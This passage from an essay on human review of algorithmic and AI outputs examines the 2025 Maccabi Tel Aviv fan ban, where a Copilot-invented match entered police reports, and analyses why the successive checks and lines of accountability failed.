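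Having a person sign the form does not automatically protect people from bad scores. Loomis had a judge, reasons and an appeal, but he could not examine how the tool had weighted the facts about him. The bank's loan officer could have told the applicant that the SCHUFA score was too low, but not why. For an appeal to work, the official has to know and disclose how she used the score, and someone has to be able to examine the score itself.

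Making a person rather than a formula responsible can also do harm. If reviewers make predictions worse, as most of the bail judges did, some people will be jailed needlessly or become victims. That may be justified for a prison sentence, where the defendant is owed reasons. It is harder to justify when police are only choosing which of two frightened women to telephone first.

### The Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

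In October 2025 a Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham, a local body that advises on safety at sports grounds, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. It relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces some of the force's key claims to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The case shows how well a series of officials checked information from an AI system, but it doesn't test how people use risk scores, because Copilot did not produce one.

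The police had good reason to expect trouble, because in early September they had received intelligence that some local people were talking of arming themselves. But their account of disorder in Amsterdam, when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024, tipped them towards a ban. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), by Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the police's first oral briefing to the safety advisory group, on 7 October, was broadly accurate.

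The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. On 10 October the force's commander for the match replied with a letter that made false statements about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's information came from an AI search. The group decided on the ban on 16 October. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors in their briefing that day, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they chose what to recommend.

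After a public outcry, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the ban, and the police gave it a longer written report. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place. Someone at the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. The error cannot have caused the original decision eight days earlier, but it was part of the case for keeping the ban.

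Some of the errors did not come from AI. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch police told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

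#### Why the checks failed

The false material got past the staff who gathered it, the commander who wrote the report, the senior officers who approved it and the advisory group. The report also bypassed part of the force's system for checking intelligence, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare it.

These people could have caught the errors without outguessing a statistical model. Anyone could have looked up whether West Ham had played Maccabi, and the force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims. Green's argument that people can't detect errors therefore doesn't explain what happened. Cooke blames confirmation bias, saying the force had formed a view of the Maccabi fans and gave too little scrutiny to evidence that supported it. The caseworkers in Douglas County similarly questioned only the scores they disliked.

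Having several people check a claim also adds little protection if each assumes that someone else has checked it. Suppose four people each have an even chance of spotting a false claim. If all four check it independently, they will all miss it about 6 percent of the time. If the last three trust the first, they will all miss it half the time.

A review from outside the force questioned the ban. Elliott's *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa* reports that a national football policing unit saw no good option and thought the "least worst" was to admit fewer away fans, or to keep the ban subject to talks with the government. That review came before the report with the invented match. The report's errors became public after The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about its claims, some of which the police did not recognise.

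The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since colleagues who knew about Copilot had not told him. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

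#### Who was responsible

As in the SCHUFA case, one body supplied the assessment and another formally made the decision, and looking only at who made the formal decision would miss most of what went wrong. The region's elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". But Cooke found that the force had argued so strongly for the ban that the advisory group had little or no option but to accept it.

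Under Elish's theory, we would expect blame to fall on whoever typed the query. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. But it is also investigating Guildford and three other officers, and it had reached no findings when it announced this in August 2026. In The Independent's *Home Secretary says she has no confidence in police boss*, the home secretary places "ultimate responsibility" on the chief constable, who has since retired.

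The blame reached the top of the force, probably in part because senior officers had signed, approved and defended the documents. This supports the argument that human decisions make it easier to hold someone accountable. But accountability came too late to help the supporters, who had already missed the match. It also depended on records, and an officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the crucial meeting with the Dutch police.

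The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables introduce strong quality checks on intelligence and risk assessments produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare any use of AI and to always have a person verify its output. An instruction to verify would, by itself, add one more check to a series that had already failed. The declaration is more promising, because a reader who knows that a claim came from Copilot has a specific reason to look up the match herself.
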